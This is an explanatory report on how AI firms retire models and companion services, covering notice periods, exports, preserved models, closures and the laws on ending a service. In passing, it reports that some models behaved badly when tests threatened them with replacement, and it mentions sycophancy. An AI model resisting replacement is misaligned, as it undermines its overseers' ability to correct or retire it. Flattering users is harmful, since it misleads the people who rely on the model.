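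OpenAI let subscribers use GPT-4o for another six months after August 2025 and left a version in the API after that, which is hard to explain if the model was too dangerous to keep. If it was safe enough to keep for those six months, the company had time to prepare people for losing it. The best answer is that routing made GPT-4o less dangerous in the meantime, much as a clinic might let a therapist go on working if a colleague took over her most serious cases.

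Retirement could still protect people overall even if it hurts many of them at first. The distress that Do and colleagues measured after platform changes seemed likely to fade within weeks, whereas a safer model would keep preventing harm for as long as people would otherwise have used the old one. But only users who stay benefit. A user who rebuilds the companion in a less careful company's app still suffers the loss and may end up with a more dangerous model. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT conversations do not include people who have left.

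## What AI companies promise when they retire a model

A company may retire a model for safety reasons, to save money or to make room for a new one. It decides how much warning to give, what users can keep and whether anyone can go back to the old model. OpenAI and Anthropic have made public promises about some of these decisions, mostly to developers. For companion apps, the best guide to what users can expect is how companies handled their most recent changes or closures.

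| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Companion apps and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the chat app | No minimum promised; usually about 30 days in 2026 | The page that promises developers 60 days sets no period for the app | None at Replika in 2023, about a week at Soulmate, three months at Doubao |
| Notice in the API | Promises six months, or three for specialised versions | Promises 60 days; gave 60 to 62 in 2026 | An app built on another company's model depends on that company's notice |
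| Continued access | GPT-4o stayed in the API after leaving ChatGPT | Kept Claude Opus 3 for paying users; no promise for other models | Replika restored its earlier version for existing users after seven weeks |
| Export or migration | Old chats continue on a newer model | Published a support page for users changing models | Pi and Character.AI offered export, Doubao a move to a sister app |
| Preservation of the model | No promise in the GPT-4o announcement | Promises to store every public model for as long as the company exists | Character.AI's models go to the buyer if the court approves the sale |

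### A month's notice in ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", but it did not promise a minimum notice period. The next table shows how much notice ChatGPT users have had. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's release notes. The latest come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes those notes.

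| Model | Announced | Left ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

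A month's notice has become usual, but OpenAI can give more or less. It announced the end of GPT-4.5 and o3 on the same day and described both as models with limited use, but it gave o3 users three times as much notice as GPT-4.5 users. It didn't explain why in its notes.

The loss of GPT-5.5 annoyed people who used it for work. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) ("Farewell, GPT-5.5") complained that OpenAI was removing the model less than six months after its launch, with no buffer period and no way to keep it as a legacy option. Users did have some warning, since Jin (2026) had reported the date nearly four weeks ahead in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* ("The new GPT-5.5 is already being retired. The model will disappear from ChatGPT on 14 October"). But unlike GPT-4o's users, who had six months, subscribers could not keep choosing the old model after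 its successor arrived.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the next model to leave ChatGPT. It arrived on 9 July 2026 and will have been there for 167 days, compared with 641 days for GPT-4o. Users have less time to become attached to each model, but anyone who does may have to start again about twice a year. OpenAI is making some exceptions. According to Releasebot, a smaller model called GPT-5.6 Luna stays in ChatGPT's work and coding products, and some workspaces that need their data processed in the United Arab Emirates keep another, GPT-5.6 Terra. None of these exceptions depends on how much a person relies on the model.

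OpenAI's notes contain no rule for how many older models ChatGPT keeps, but the dates suggest that OpenAI removes a model once it has at least two successors. It removed GPT-5.1 six days after releasing GPT-5.4. When it removed GPT-5.5, it directed users to two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It is removing GPT-5.6 Sol after the release of both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. A user who knew this pattern could guess when OpenAI would remove a favourite model, but a published rule would make guessing unnecessary.

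A month is long enough for users to say goodbye to the old model and try the new one while the old one is still available. Blake reported on 24 November that GPT-6.2 was already rolling out, so many subscribers have about four weeks with both models, much as a therapy client might have joint sessions with the old and new therapist. But this only helps subscribers who know about the change, and few people read release notes. The planned retirement date is also two days before Christmas, when many counsellors are away and some lonely people probably use their companions most.

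### Developers get a longer and firmer promise

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, and at least three months for specialised versions. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It also emails customers using the model. ChatGPT users, including those who rely on it for company, have no comparable guarantee.

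OpenAI's conduct has roughly matched these promises. VentureBeat reported that developers had about three months to move off the chat version of GPT-4o before its API shutdown in February 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that users of older image models got six months, twice the minimum. A model can also stay available past its shutdown date. A developer's note in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread listing shutdown dates for 2026, says that a coding model due to shut down on 16 January still worked on the 20th.

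Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It used to give developers much more, including 181 days for Claude 2, which it retired in July 2025, and 189 days for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. For every retirement date it announced in 2026, it gave between 60 and 62 days' notice.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, about a year after its release. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will stay in the API until at least November 2027. Google similarly lists shutdown dates for its Gemini models. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its business customers, goes further by setting the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead. However, it reserves the right to retire a model early if it finds a security problem.

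A retirement date set at launch could help people with AI companions too. A trainee therapist can tell a new client in the first session when the training ends, so the client can decide how much to take on. A chat app could show the model's retirement date next to its name. This would not stop people from becoming attached, but it would make the end less of a shock.

Notice to developers doesn't automatically reach the people who use their apps. Suppose a small company runs a companion app on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model on 30 November. The company then had 61 days to test a replacement, rewrite its characters' instructions and warn its users. If it waited until the replacement was working properly, 50 days later, its users got 11 days' notice. AI companies would protect users better if they required developers to pass the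 warning on within, say, a week.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 mainly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered much of what people had liked about it.

ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* translated the 0.1% into roughly 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in 2025. That applies a daily share to a weekly count. If half of those users opened ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000. But some people may have used GPT-4o only once or twice a week, so its total number of users could have been higher than the number on any one day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), an August announcement in Japanese about improvements to GPT-5.6 Sol, reported one billion weekly users. By ChatAI's method,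 0.1% would now be a million people.

The share of users who chose GPT-4o, 0.1%, was low partly because only paying subscribers, a minority of users, could select it after August 2025. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen it. OpenAI had also made a newer model the default, and its router moved some emotional conversations away from GPT-4o even when a subscriber had picked it.

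The users who still chose the old model were also likely to be the ones who cared most about it, since people who were happy with GPT-5 had stopped choosing it. A low share therefore shows that retiring a model will affect few people, but it may also indicate that the effect on them will be large.

OpenAI's second reason deserves more weight because it concerns what users would have in place of GPT-4o. The company had brought the model back in 2025 for subscribers who needed more time to move their creative work and who preferred its warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could also now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

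Such controls could prevent one kind of loss, a companion turning cold, which people mourned in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. But a warmth setting can't restore a particular sense of humour, or the way a model responded to what someone had left unsaid. It would probably not have brought Rui back for the user who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o.

The model underneath the settings also kept changing. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026. On 10 February, three days before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it updated the model again to make its replies more measured. On 11 March, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, which it had presented as an answer to GPT-4o's fans. Someone who switched to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o was removed had it for less than four weeks.

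### What users can take with them

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, old conversations stay where they are and continue on a newer model. For example, OpenAI moved users of GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant automatically. This is good for informational continuity, but users can easily reopen a conversation from last month without realising that the model has changed.

People who have built a companion as a custom GPT face a more complicated move. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, though it has given some business and government workspaces until February 2027. Creators can convert their GPTs into a new format called plugins. According to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT in December* (2026), the instructions, reference files and connected apps carry over, but the choice of model and custom links to outside software do not. Past conversations remain accessible.

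The converted version is private at first, so a person who has spent a year talking to someone else's character can use the new version only if the creator converts it and shares it again. If the creator doesn't, the character will be gone. The user could still read the old chats and try to write new instructions from them, much as Soulmate's users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere.

OpenAI is retiring ChatGPT's older voices, Advanced Voice and Standard Voice, on the same day, 11 December. *Mga note ng pag-release*, OpenAI's release notes in Filipino, gave a month's notice on 10 November. The reason was similar to the one for GPT-4o: almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT aloud already uses GPT-Live, the voice model OpenAI launched in July.

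Suppose a man has built his companion as a custom GPT, writes to her using GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes talks with ChatGPT in Advanced Voice. He loses the custom GPT and the voice on 11 December, then the model on 23 December. Each notice is reasonable by itself, but he couldn't learn from any one of them that nearly everything he recognises will change before Christmas. A company could avoid this by checking which users several retirements would affect at once and spacing those retirements out. It could also keep the voice until he had got used to the new model.

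For people who want to leave, an export matters more than automatic migration. Inflection provided one when it limited free use of its assistant Pi in 2024, and when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it reminded users that they could export their data. An export preserves the conversations if the company fails, and it lets users move to another app or keep the conversations as a memento. But it doesn't include the model, and few people know how to turn thousands of messages into useful instructions for a new one. A short summary that the user has corrected would often help more.

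### Claude Opus 3 and the promise to keep old models

Anthropic has made the broadest promise about the models themselves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It cited four drawbacks of retirement as reasons: users lose models they value, researchers lose the chance to study them, models might have interests of their own, and some models had behaved badly in tests that threatened them with replacement.

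The promise to store a model makes its return possible but doesn't help a user who wants to talk to it now. Anthropic has said that it hopes to make past models available again, but has not given a date. The findings of Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that such a vague hope could keep some users from moving on. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it doesn't protect users from the kind of failure that closed Soulmate.

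A support page with advice for people who have to change models is more immediately useful. Anthropic published a pilot version after a trial "retirement interview" with Claude Sonnet 3.6, in which the model's answers included a request for more help for these users. The suggestion was sensible, but surveying users would have been a better way to find out what help they wanted.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it announced that the model would remain available to everyone with a paid claude.ai account and that developers could apply for API access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were especially fond of its character, which the company describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues.

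OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4o, removing it from the chat app but keeping it in the API. That suits a business whose software depends on the model. Anthropic's approach is better for someone who uses the model as a companion, because they can stay in the app they know without programming or paying a second bill.

However, Anthropic made no promise to treat other models as it treated Opus 3, so users attached to them can't count on it. It retired seven more from its API between February and November 2026, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The public list of dates covers only its developer platforms, so it doesn't show how much notice users of the claude.ai app got.

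Users must also pay for access to Opus 3. The price may be fair for a user who is fond of the model, but an attached user is less able to refuse it. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had applied for 13-hour shifts to afford the subscription that brought GPT-4o back. A company that reserves old models for subscribers profits from attachments it may be worried about.

### What it costs to keep a model

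Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because of cost. The expense and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A company has to load each model onto chips before it can answer anyone, and to provide quick replies, it has to keep those chips ready even when hardly anyone is using the model. Engineers must also keep the old model working every time they change the software around it.

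The strength of this argument depends on how many people use the model. Suppose, for illustration, that just keeping a model ready costs $2 million a year. That is $5 per user if 400,000 people use it, less than most people pay for a month's subscription, but $5,000 per user if only 400 do. OpenAI's 0.1% figure is therefore a weaker argument than it looks, because a tiny share of ChatGPT's users can still be a large number of people to divide the cost among.

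OpenAI's conduct weakens the argument further. It left GPT-4o in the API when it removed the model from ChatGPT, and did the same with GPT-5.5 in October, so it was still paying to run some version of each. Keeping a model in ChatGPT does take extra work, since OpenAI has to test it with the app's memory, filters and router, and remains responsible for its old faults. But removing a model only from ChatGPT saves less than switching it off altogether.

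Critics add that retiring a model leaves users with extra expense and work. 新智元 argues that newer models use more computation before they answer, so people forced off a small, reliable model may have to pay more for the same job. That is not true of every new model. According to Releasebot, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 did better than its predecessors on demanding tasks while producing less text. Users also lose time, as did the creative professional who had to rebuild a way of working when GPT-4o disappeared.

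A company could keep an old model available more cheaply by slowing its replies or loading it only at certain hours. This would frustrate programmers, but someone who writes to a companion every evening might accept a one-minute wait. Publishing the parameters would shift the expense to whoever wanted to run the model. However, the company would also give up trade secrets and any chance of correcting the model's faults, which is a serious objection for GPT-4o.

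On balance, cost justifies retiring most models eventually, but it does little to justify short notice. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3, even though few people used it, and could presumably have done the same for GPT-4o, whose users had much more to lose.

### Character.AI's gradual closure to teenagers

Character.AI is a rare example of a company that reduced access in steps. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

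The company presented this as a safety measure after regulators and others asked how open-ended chat affects teenagers. If such conversations were harming some of them, a long farewell period would have prolonged the harm. An overnight ban would have been hard on a teenager who talked to a character every day. Four weeks of shrinking limits was a compromise between the two.

Nobody knows whether the steps helped. A daily limit gives a teenager time to find something else to do in the evening, and perhaps to tell a parent what is about to happen. It might also make the remaining minutes more precious and each day's cut-off another small loss. Do and colleagues' data can't show whether the steps helped, because they don't separate teenagers' posts from everyone else's. Character.AI could have found out by lowering the limit at different speeds for different groups and asking the teenagers how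 they were doing.

Adults could keep talking to the characters, so a 16-year-old lost a companion who was still there for other people, which is closer to a break-up than a death. Telling such a user that the character is gone would be untrue, and suggesting that they can resume at 18 might keep them waiting for two years. The honest approach is to tell them that the company no longer thinks these conversations are suitable for people their age, explain why, and say where else they can turn.

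### Keeping a companion or letting it go

Companies have put most of their effort into making the next model acceptable, through automatic migration, personality settings and instructions that carry over. These measures suit people who want the relationship to continue and people who just want to get on with their work. They do much less for users who have decided that their companion will not survive the move. Those users may want a last conversation, a copy of their past ones and an app that doesn't greet them afterward in an imitation of the companion's voice.

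The case for continued access is strongest when the old model is reasonably safe and many people still depend on it. Users keep what they value, and nobody has to judge whether their attachment is healthy. But access can't last forever, since companies fail and old software becomes harder to run. After another three years with Opus 3, a user may find it harder to lose or may have lost interest. The experiments on companions lasted hours at most, so they can't show which is more likely.

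Helping people let go of an old model also carries a risk, because a company that wants to cut costs has an interest in believing that its users would be better off without it. The small fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks is weak evidence for that belief, since most of them used ChatGPT for work.

The best default seems to be to keep both the old and new models available for about three months, with a firm last day. People who want to move can compare the two and correct what the new one has stored about them. Others can use the time to finish with the old one. The three-month figure is a judgment, not a research finding, but OpenAI has already provided that much overlap for o3, and Doubao gave users the same time to move their characters. If the old model is dangerous, the period should be shorter, and the company should say why.

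At the end of the overlap, the app could ask each user whether to transfer the companion's name, instructions and memories to the new model, store them or delete them. Automatic migration transfers them for everyone, including people who would rather say goodbye.

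## Professional duties and laws on ending a service

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much overlap or notice to give, whereas courts and professional codes limit how doctors and therapists may end care. A few laws now limit AI companies too. China has regulated the end of companion services since July 2026, and a court in Delaware will soon decide what happens to the private conversations of Character.AI's users.

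### What clinicians owe when care ends

A doctor may stop treating a patient, but not suddenly while the patient still needs care. American courts call such a sudden withdrawal abandonment, and a patient harmed by it can sue. Under the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, doctors should give patients enough notice to find someone else and help transfer care where appropriate. Thirty days' notice is a common rule of thumb in the United States, but someone halfway through chemotherapy, or living in a town with one psychiatrist, may need longer.

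How much notice a doctor should give before ending care depends on how hard it is to find a new doctor. Applied literally to ChatGPT, that rule would justify giving no notice, since a new model is available immediately. People with AI companions still need notice, because they may want to say goodbye or save their conversations, and anyone who uses a companion to stay safe needs time to arrange other support.

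The medical code also requires doctors to keep old records and send copies wherever the patient asks, including when the doctor retires or sells the practice.

Under the American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code, psychologists should make reasonable efforts to arrange in advance for their clients' care in case the psychologist falls ill, dies, moves or retires. They should also plan how someone else will take over and protect the clients' records. A psychologist who takes a job should try to settle who will be responsible for clients if the job ends, putting the clients' welfare first.

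Psychologists should end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. They should first talk with the client about the ending and suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the client's or insurer's actions prevent this. These duties require psychologists to make an effort but don't guarantee that the client will find an equally good provider. In some older studies, most clients dropped out after a transfer.

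### Which duties could bind a company

Clinicians' duties begin when they agree to treat a particular person. They can lose their licence if they fail in those duties, and they have assessed the patient and can judge what further care the patient needs. A chatbot company has no such licence and has neither agreed to treat its users nor assessed them, so it can't responsibly decide that a user is ready to finish or choose a suitable therapist for them.

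Other duties don't require clinical judgment. Any company can warn people in time, let them take their records, keep their information confidential and tell them where else to get help. Electricity suppliers, for example, usually have to warn customers before cutting them off, even though they have no clinical relationship with them.

The best reason to impose such duties on an AI company is that it invited people to rely on it. American tort law has a similar principle for volunteers. A passer-by who starts helping an injured stranger need not continue indefinitely, but may be liable for physical harm if they stop in a way that leaves the stranger worse off than before the help began. This could happen if other drivers passed by because they saw someone helping. Shutting down a companion app could similarly leave a user worse off if they had given up a support group because the app was always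 available. This would be hard to prove in court, and grief alone would probably not count as physical harm.

On this view, the more reliance a company has encouraged, the more it owes its users. A character that presents itself as a therapist encourages far more emotional reliance than a coding tool does. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which such a character on Character.AI promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company's general disclaimer that the characters weren't real does little to cancel a specific promise made in the middle of an intimate conversation.

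Heavier duties also have drawbacks. A start-up that had to fund a long wind-down might never launch a product that would have helped people, and a bankrupt company may have no money left for one. Companies could deal with much of the second problem by setting aside a small sum at launch, enough to keep exports and a help page running for a few months.

### Woebot's closures

Woebot was a mental-health chatbot that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. It came closer to a clinical service than most companion chatbots do, so it is a fair test of how much of a clinician's duty a company will take on.

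In spring 2025, Woebot Health emailed users that it would retire its app on 30 June. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), published on 28 April, reports that users could download their conversations until the last day and that the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July. Users therefore had about two months' notice, twice the rule of thumb for doctors. The article mentions no referral to other care.

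Some users were patients of clinics that had recommended the app. In 2023 Woebot Health signed a three-year partnership with Akron Children's, an Ohio hospital system, and clinicians in three rural communities suggested Woebot to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety. Another provider, Virtua Health, could offer it to adults waiting for an appointment. When the app closed, these patients still had a clinic responsible for them, while people who had found Woebot on their own may have had nobody. Even with a clinic, a teenager in a rural area may have had few other sources of help.

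A clinic could take over a patient's care more easily if it knew what the patient had told the chatbot. Woebot Health said in its privacy policy that it might share more data with a clinical partner than with an employer. However, a reviewer for the American Psychiatric Association had found it unclear whether the app could send data to a provider.

Some British users had already lost access to Woebot two years earlier, with less notice but a better referral. On 5 April 2023, Racing Welfare (2023), a charity for people who work in horse racing, announced that Woebot would stop working for its users on 24 April. Users were to get an email on the day of the announcement and a reminder on the 19th. The charity acknowledged that the news might be distressing and gave the number of its own support line, staffed day and night by trained counsellors. GroceryAid, a charity for grocery workers, likewise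 gave a free helpline number in its *Woebot Update* when its users lost access at the end of March.

Both groups of users could therefore turn to a charity that acted as an intermediary between them and the software company. A developer could provide a similar safeguard at little cost by agreeing with a helpline or clinic, before launch, on what each will do if the product closes.

The arrangements for records were less satisfactory. Racing Welfare's users could download only their own side of the conversations, so a new counsellor would see answers such as "Yes, most nights" without the questions. GroceryAid's users had to ask for a copy. Racing Welfare said that all user data would be deleted by 1 May, a week after access ended, whereas doctors keep records for years in case a patient needs them. Quick deletion protects privacy, but anyone who missed two emails in April lost all their records.

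Safety can also be a reason to close. The founder of Yara AI, a therapy chatbot with a few thousand users at most, told Fortune (2025) that he shut it down partly because he doubted he could make it safe enough. The company had also run out of money, and his doubts made him reluctant to ask an interested investor for more. The psychologists' code would support his decision, since under it therapists must stop therapy that does harm, though they should still suggest other help where they can.

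### China's measures and the removals of July 2026

Five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on humanlike AI interaction on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools, and probably don't apply to providers outside China.

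Article 8 of the interim measures on anthropomorphic interactive AI services, translated in full by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), forbids providers from indulging users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Article 10 says that replacing social contact or encouraging dependence must not be a goal of the service. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors.

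These articles do not ban companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companionship services for older people. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, Article 18 requires the provider to remind them that they are talking to an AI, which is much milder than taking the companion away.

Article 20 requires a provider that stops offering the service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to announce the closure promptly. Article 10 requires providers to define safety requirements for every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination, but doesn't say what the requirements should be. Replacing one version with another may also require a new safety assessment under Article 22 if new technology changes the service significantly.

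On the day the measures took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed the characters users had built. The table compares the law's requirements with what happened.

| | What the measures require | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for adults | Allowed, within the limits on dependence | Doubao and Qwen ended theirs |
| Notice | In advance, with no minimum period | One user saw a notice 12 days before |
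| Chat records | Users must be able to copy and delete them | Doubao suggested screenshots and shared text, and kept data until 15 October |
| Moving a companion | No duty | Doubao sent users to its sister app, Maoxiang |
| Support after a closure | No specific duty | No public reply to complaints by mid-August |

ByteDance sent users to Maoxiang to recreate the same characters, which is the clearest sign that the law didn't force it to remove every character. According to 爱范儿, Doubao ended the character feature because of product changes and pressure to comply.

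Caution may explain much of this. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and checking their ages and watching them for dependence would be a large task for a secondary feature. The fines are small for such a company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. Vague rules also give a company reason to remove more than the law requires. The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for defining key concepts poorly and leaving it unclear who is regulated.

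Doubao's three-month window also offered less than its length suggests, because users couldn't talk to their characters after 15 July. They could only save or transfer what was left, so they never had the old and new companions at the same time.

冷杉RECORD describes a graduate student, Xiaojing, who had talked to a character from her favourite game for 673 days when she saw the removal notice on 3 July. The official transfer didn't work for her because somebody else had created the character. She tried to rebuild him in another app, but he talked incoherently. Another user, Zhan Wei, discovered the removal three days late. She had been dealing with a death in her family and wanted to talk to her companion about it. Someone in a crisis may not open an app, and so may miss a notice that appears only inside it.

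By mid-August, users had filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer platforms. Many insisted that they were defending their digital intellectual property and were not emotionally dependent on the characters. This was a sensible argument under rules that treat dependence as a harm, but it also means that these users might give a misleading answer if a platform asked whether they needed support.

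Some users did become dependent. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) includes an interview with a woman named Chen, who had modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The chats became an addiction and made it harder for her to move on, which is the kind of harm the measures aim to prevent. Yet when the character disappeared, she was overcome with grief. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a different platform, but neither felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

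Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who used to chat with her character for more than five hours a day, told Sixth Tone that she understood the regulatory and business reasons but not the bluntness. The law would have allowed a tapering period for adults like her, similar to the one Character.AI gave teenagers.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy raises a different problem, because the companions may survive under a new owner and users may not want that owner to have their records. The company filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character.AI's chief executive blamed legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' fear of lawsuits. The platform had about 12 million monthly users, including at least two million children. Disney's $20 million offer to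 license some of the technology excluded users' chats.

In an American bankruptcy, if the company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal data, the court generally can't approve a sale that breaks the policy without first hearing from a privacy ombudsman. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman anyway, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge encouraged the company on 30 October to consider one but didn't require it.

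On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before, as its opening bidder for the platform. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million under terms that put no limits on how it could use or resell the data. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts and included internal risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged. A record that someone once seemed suicidal could help a new owner respond safely, but it could do great damage if misused.

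The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and chats users had as children, and that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards in companion-chatbot laws. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would have had no duty to honour deletion requests. Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

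Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). When Character.AI announced the result on 2 December, it denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said the new owner would keep running the platform. Excluding under-18s' accounts meets part of the minimum the states had asked for.

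The dispute over adults' chats continues. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, but it is now scheduled for 7 and 8 December. As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale, which the company hopes to complete around the end of the month.

In this case, informational continuity conflicts with privacy. An adult can continue last night's story in January only if the new owner has the chat history. When a doctor sells a practice, the buyer takes on a professional duty of confidentiality, and patients can have their records sent elsewhere. The buyer of a chatbot platform has no such duty unless a law, a contract or the court imposes one.

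The court could make the buyer keep Character.AI's existing privacy promises and let each adult choose whether to transfer, export or delete their chats. Many people won't answer. Deleting their chats would be unfair to anyone who couldn't respond in time, such as someone in hospital, and giving the chats to the buyer would treat silence as consent. The buyer could instead lock each unclaimed history until its owner next logs in and decides. Teenagers should also get a chance to export their chats before the platform changes hands.

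China's measures are stricter on this point. Article 16 prohibits providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties without the users' explicit consent, unless another law allows it.

### Consumer, companion and medical-device law

The European Union's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers some protection when a company changes a digital service they use over time. Under Article 19, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The company must also explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer.

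If a change worsens the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also describe it reasonably far in advance, for example by email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. Suppose a woman in Lyon has paid for a year of a companion app, and after four months a new model makes her companion's replies cold. If the change counts as more than minor, she can cancel and get a refund for the remaining months.

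But a refund won't bring back the companion she wants. A more useful part of Article 19 removes the right to cancel if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract. This gives companies a modest legal incentive to keep an old model available.

It is uncertain how courts would treat a change of personality. The directive's test is objective and based on what is normal for that type of service, so users of an app sold for companionship should have a stronger case than people who came to love ChatGPT while using it for work. The directive can also cover people who provide personal data instead of paying. But Article 19 concerns services that continue, so it wouldn't have kept Soulmate open.

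California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to remind known minors to take breaks. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law as enacted requires operators to give notice, a data export or a farewell period when a companion changes or disappears. The crisis procedures apply during conversations, so they don't protect a user whose crisis is caused by losing the companion.

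Medical-device law has the strictest rules on changes. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat an illness can count as a device, and a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker of AI software can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

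A similar plan for companion apps would require a company to decide, before switching model versions, which failures would stop the switch. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and such a plan might have included one. Most companion apps don't claim to treat an illness, so they fall outside these rules. The plans also govern changes to a product but don't require anyone to keep offering it.

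Strict regulatory review may cause a service to close sooner. In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot programme for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but isn't approval. When Woebot closed its app in 2025, its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that made no medical claims remained available to the same users without that review.
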